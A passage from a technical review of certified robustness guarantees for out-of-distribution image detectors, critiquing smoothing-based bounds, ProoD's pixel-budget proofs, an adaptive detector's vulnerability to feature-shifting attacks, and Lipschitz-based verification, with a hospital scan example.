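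$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) + p.$$

The proof shows that smoothing limits the probability's rise to at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of length. Multiplying this rate by the radius gives the first term, and $\sigma$ cancels.

| $p$ | Radius for $\sigma = 0.12$ | Limit on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | None | None |
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 |
| 0.66 | 0.049 | 0.99 |
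| 0.90 | 0.154 | 1.92 |

The bound is informative only when $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.66, because above that range it exceeds 1, which no probability can. Even at the top of the range, it covers a change of less than a quarter of a brightness level per pixel in a CIFAR image.

Smoothing certificates can give a better bound on the average output. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes them as using only $p$ and the size of the permitted change. For Gaussian noise and a change of length $r$, the standard limit is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$. This limit never exceeds 1 and also works when $p$ is below 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and $r = 0.05$, a confidence of 0.45 can rise to at most 0.61.

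Franco and colleagues instead gave every image with $p$ of 0.5 or less a score of 0, as if no attacker could raise its confidence. They also applied the upper limit to familiar images, although a guarantee should use those images' actual confidence. Suppose a familiar image has $p = 0.8$ and an unfamiliar one has $p = 0.7$. Their upper limits are 1.47 and 1.12, so the pair counts as correctly ranked. But under the standard limit, an attacker could raise the unfamiliar image's confidence to 0.85 within its radius, above the familiar image's 0.8.

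The guaranteed AUROCs from this bound, such as 88.97% for DISTRO, are therefore not proven minimums. ATOM's guaranteed AUROC was 97.15%, but an attack with a per-pixel budget of 0.01 reduced its AUROC to 44.65%. These figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the attack had a different budget and targeted the unsmoothed model. Still, a hospital that relied on the 97.15% figure would badly overestimate its protection.

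### What a pixel-budget proof leaves out

A correct proof still covers only the images that researchers tested. IBP puts an upper limit on the model's confidence around each one, but nothing guarantees that the limit will be low for an image of a new disease. ProoD's discriminator learns from outliers, and the results suggest that the type of outlier matters. In all three main experiments, the training outliers were photographs, and the weakest guarantee was against smooth noise, which looks least like a photograph.

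ProoD also does not protect familiar images. Meinke and colleagues chose not to protect them because robust training on them reduces accuracy, and because some altered familiar images arguably should count as unfamiliar. An attacker could therefore still cause false alarms or, as the 2.69% accuracy shows, change the diagnosis of a familiar disease without triggering a referral.

The guarantees also cover only changes within a set pixel budget. Meinke and colleagues recalculated ProoD's guarantees at a larger budget of 8/255, without retraining. With animals as the familiar images, the guaranteed AUROC fell from 67.4% to 57.0% against aircraft and from 57.5% to 42.8% against flowers. Other kinds of change can exceed a pixel budget without looking suspicious. Brightening a whole scan by 2% of the full brightness range is twice the budget of 0.01, and shifting it sideways by one pixel can change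 the values along sharp edges by much more.

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk if users expect too much from it, and note that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes. A useful claim about an OOD detector would specify the attack budget, which images the attacker may alter, the unfamiliar images tested and the guaranteed FPR95.

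### Newer guarantees

Most recent proofs do not cover an unfamiliar image disguised by small pixel changes. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms for a threshold set on familiar data alone, but the proof does not limit how many unfamiliar scans the detector misses.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how large that omission can be. Its detector, WARDEN, keeps learning from the inputs it receives and has a proven limit on false alarms. In a stress test, an attacker moved the features of each unfamiliar input part of the way towards the nearest familiar example:

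| Distance moved | Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The guarantee held throughout, even though detection failed. At the hospital, the detector would go from catching about 12 in 20 unfamiliar scans to catching none, and its false-alarm rate would look slightly better. This attacker could change the features directly, which is easier than altering them through small changes to the pixels.

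Other work relies on a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) builds networks in which this constant is at most 1, so a small change can disguise an unfamiliar image only if its score is already close to the threshold. If the image scores 0.8 above the threshold, the attacker needs a change of length at least 0.8, which is about 3.7/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image.

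The same idea can be used to detect attacks on familiar images. If a small change has pushed an image into the wrong class, the image must still be close to the boundary between the classes, so a system can catch the attack by refusing every image near a boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proves that this catches every successful attack within the budget if the constant is known exactly. However, the system also refuses unaltered images near a boundary. For ordinary networks, the constant is only an estimate and the proof depends on it, although the method still caught at least 99% of attacks in the paper's ImageNet tests.

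The most direct recent work on OOD detectors also relies on an estimated constant. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang et al., 2025) presents Vood, a program that checks a detector without access to its weights. Vood measures the OOD score at several points and uses the estimated constant to bound the score between them. Suppose a scan scores 2.0 at normal brightness and 2.4 when it is 0.1 brighter, and the detector flags everything above 1.5. If the score changes by at most 10 per unit of brightness, as estimated, it cannot fall below 1.7 between the two points, so the detector will flag the scan throughout. But if the true maximum rate is 20, the score could fall to 1.2 and the scan could pass. Vood adds a safety factor to its estimate, but the result can still be wrong if the estimate is too low.

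*CalCErt* (2026) applies a similar approximation to medical images. It limits how much a classifier's confidence can differ from its accuracy when an attacker alters the image, so that close to 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. That could help a doctor decide how much to trust an answer about a disease the classifier was trained on, but for any other disease, none of the classes is correct.
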